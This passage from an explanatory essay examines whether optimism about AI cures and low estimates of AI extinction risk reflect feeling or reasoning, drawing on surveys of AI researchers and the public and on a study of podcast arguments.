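If people judge AI in the same way, reading Amodei's essay on the cures could make them less afraid of extinction, although the essay assumes that things go right. Reading about extinction could also make them doubt the cures. But Efendic and colleagues stress that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feelings cause the effect. People might instead be inferring, for instance, that an industry careful enough to be safe is probably also good at its job.

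### What AI researchers believe

The best-known survey of AI researchers suggests that the criticized combination is fairly common among them but not the majority view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports responses collected from 5 to 24 October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading outlets for AI research, about 15% of those contacted. The survey asked respondents to assume that someone eventually builds machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then divided 100% probability among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

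About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. So about 35% of all respondents (0.683 × 0.516) thought good outcomes were more likely and put the chance of an extremely bad one below 5%. The share who held the criticized view that AI will cure aging and poses little danger was probably smaller, because "little danger" meant a chance of 1% or less in the earlier figures, and a good outcome need not include a cure for aging.

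Optimists saw less danger than other respondents. By the same arithmetic, 48% of the optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with about 78% of the non-optimists. This difference is weak evidence of the affect heuristic, because each person's answers had to add up to 100%. Anyone who gave more to the good outcomes had less left for the bad ones, whatever they felt about AI.

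Small probabilities in surveys are also unreliable. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people had first seen the odds of some unlikely events. A researcher who answered 5% might therefore have given a much lower number if asked differently. Wording may also have affected the respondents' forecasts of AI's progress. In aggregate, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about every occupation. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising because the two questions are so similar, and they could not explain it.

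Critics of the survey also worry about who chose to answer. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who ignored her own invitation, suggests that such surveys attract junior people and people eager to be heard. Grace, in *FAQ*, an October 2025 post defending the methods, replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median probability given for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 5%, both among all respondents and among those who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so a few worried enthusiasts can't account for that figure.

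*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and larger survey, but one that asks a less useful question. It covers more than 4,000 AI researchers, although Grace puts the response rate at only 4%. According to Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, 54% of the researchers expected more benefits than risks, compared with 13% of the British public. Tech Brew (2025) reports that researchers who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely to see more benefits than risks and to favor fast development. That comes close to the pattern critics describe, since these researchers expect very capable AI and are hopeful about it. But someone can think the benefits outweigh the risks and still think the risks are enormous, as do people who would accept a large chance of extinction for the sake of the cures.

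Other people who expect powerful AI soon are far more worried. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected AI to outdo people at every task by 2030. Three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Epoch AI considers such views fairly common within the AI safety community, so these forecasters don't represent AI researchers in general. But their answers show that people can expect AI to become very capable without thinking the risk is low.

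### Benefit and risk in the same survey

To see whether the two judgments go together, researchers have to ask the same people about both without making the answers add up to a fixed total. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) did this in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveying 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person read 15 statements about what AI might do within ten years, drawn at random from a list of 71, and rated how useful each development would be and how much risk it would pose to them personally.

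The correlation between a person's average benefit and risk ratings was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts (plausible range −0.45 to −0.12). Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in risk ratings that benefit ratings account for, which is about 41% for the public and 9% for the experts.

Part of the correlation may come from the random draw of statements. Someone who got several about crime and war would have good reason to rate risk high and benefit low, and someone who got medicine and education would have good reason to do the opposite. But the draw affected both groups, so it doesn't easily explain why the correlation was much stronger among the public.

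*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same German answers, compares the statements instead of the people. Developments rated more useful tended to be rated less risky, with a correlation of −0.52. Respondents rated medical diagnosis the most useful of the 71 developments and better health the third most useful, and they rated criminal misuse the riskiest. This correlation is hardly evidence of bias, because an AI that reads scans really is more useful and less dangerous to most people than one that helps criminals.

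Two of the statements are close to the beliefs that critics say conflict. The experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI will improve our health, and less likely that it will destroy humanity. However, this comparison between groups does not show whether the experts who were most hopeful about health were also the least worried about destruction. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that they saw both risks and benefits in AI.

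### How reasoning could produce the same pattern

Expectations of cures and of catastrophe can be negatively correlated even if feelings don't influence either one. Suppose half of a group thinks that people can control AI, and gives the cures a 60% chance of arriving and a catastrophe a 1% chance. The other half thinks that people can't control it, and gives each a 30% chance. The correlation between the two estimates would be −1, the strongest possible, even though everyone may have based both estimates on their belief about control. Expecting a catastrophe to come first is also a reason to expect fewer cures.

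Beliefs about capability have the opposite effect. People who think AI will soon be able to do almost anything have reason to give higher estimates for both cures and risk than people who think it is mostly hype. A survey that includes many people of both kinds could find a correlation near zero. This might be why the experts' correlation was weaker, but the experts might also have been less inclined to judge by feeling. The ratings are consistent with both explanations.

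People's arguments about AI provide another kind of evidence. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted in December 2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast and sort each premise into one of five types: fact, forecast, definition, claim about causes or value judgment. On existential risk, Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, one optimistic and one pessimistic, and judged the conclusions contradictory in 82% of them. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and claims about causes.

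The main example compares Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that will block manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares controlling a superintelligence forever to writing the most complex program in history and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Someone could accept LeCun's account, and so expect little danger, without caring about cancer or aging.

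Koçak and colleagues note that they analyzed only the reasoning people express, which may differ from what led to their opinions. People often decide by feeling and find reasons later, and podcast guests have usually had plenty of time to do so. The study therefore shows that optimists can give reasons for their optimism, but not that those reasons caused it.

Some experts may give low estimates of risk because they don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Someone who had never heard of instrumental convergence might see little danger without being especially hopeful about medicine. But unfamiliarity can't explain every low estimate, because the respondents in Grace's survey who had thought least about the subject had the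 same median estimate as everyone else.

A better test would be to repeat the nuclear power experiment with AI as the subject, telling people only about the cures and seeing whether their estimates of the danger fell. Researchers would have to choose the passage carefully, because someone who read that AI could produce vaccines much faster would have a good reason to worry less about an engineered pathogen. A passage about slowing the aging of skin would give nobody a reason to change their estimate of the risk of extinction, so a fall after reading it would be much better evidence that people were judging by feeling.

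### Motives on both sides

People who fear death, or who are watching someone they love die, have a strong motive to believe that AI will bring cures safely. Executives raising money have a motive to say so. These motives are good reasons to check their estimates carefully, but they don't show that the estimates are wrong.

Wanting the cures doesn't always make people play down the danger. Amodei has personal reasons to want medicine to advance quickly, and he has a company to finance, yet he warns of catastrophe.

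Fear can distort judgment, as hope can. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, reading about a technology's risks lowered people's opinion of its benefits by about one point, while reading about its benefits lowered their estimate of the risks by 0.6 points. A critic who fears AI may therefore be too quick to dismiss the cures, and neither that fear nor an optimist's hope is evidence of how safe AI will be.
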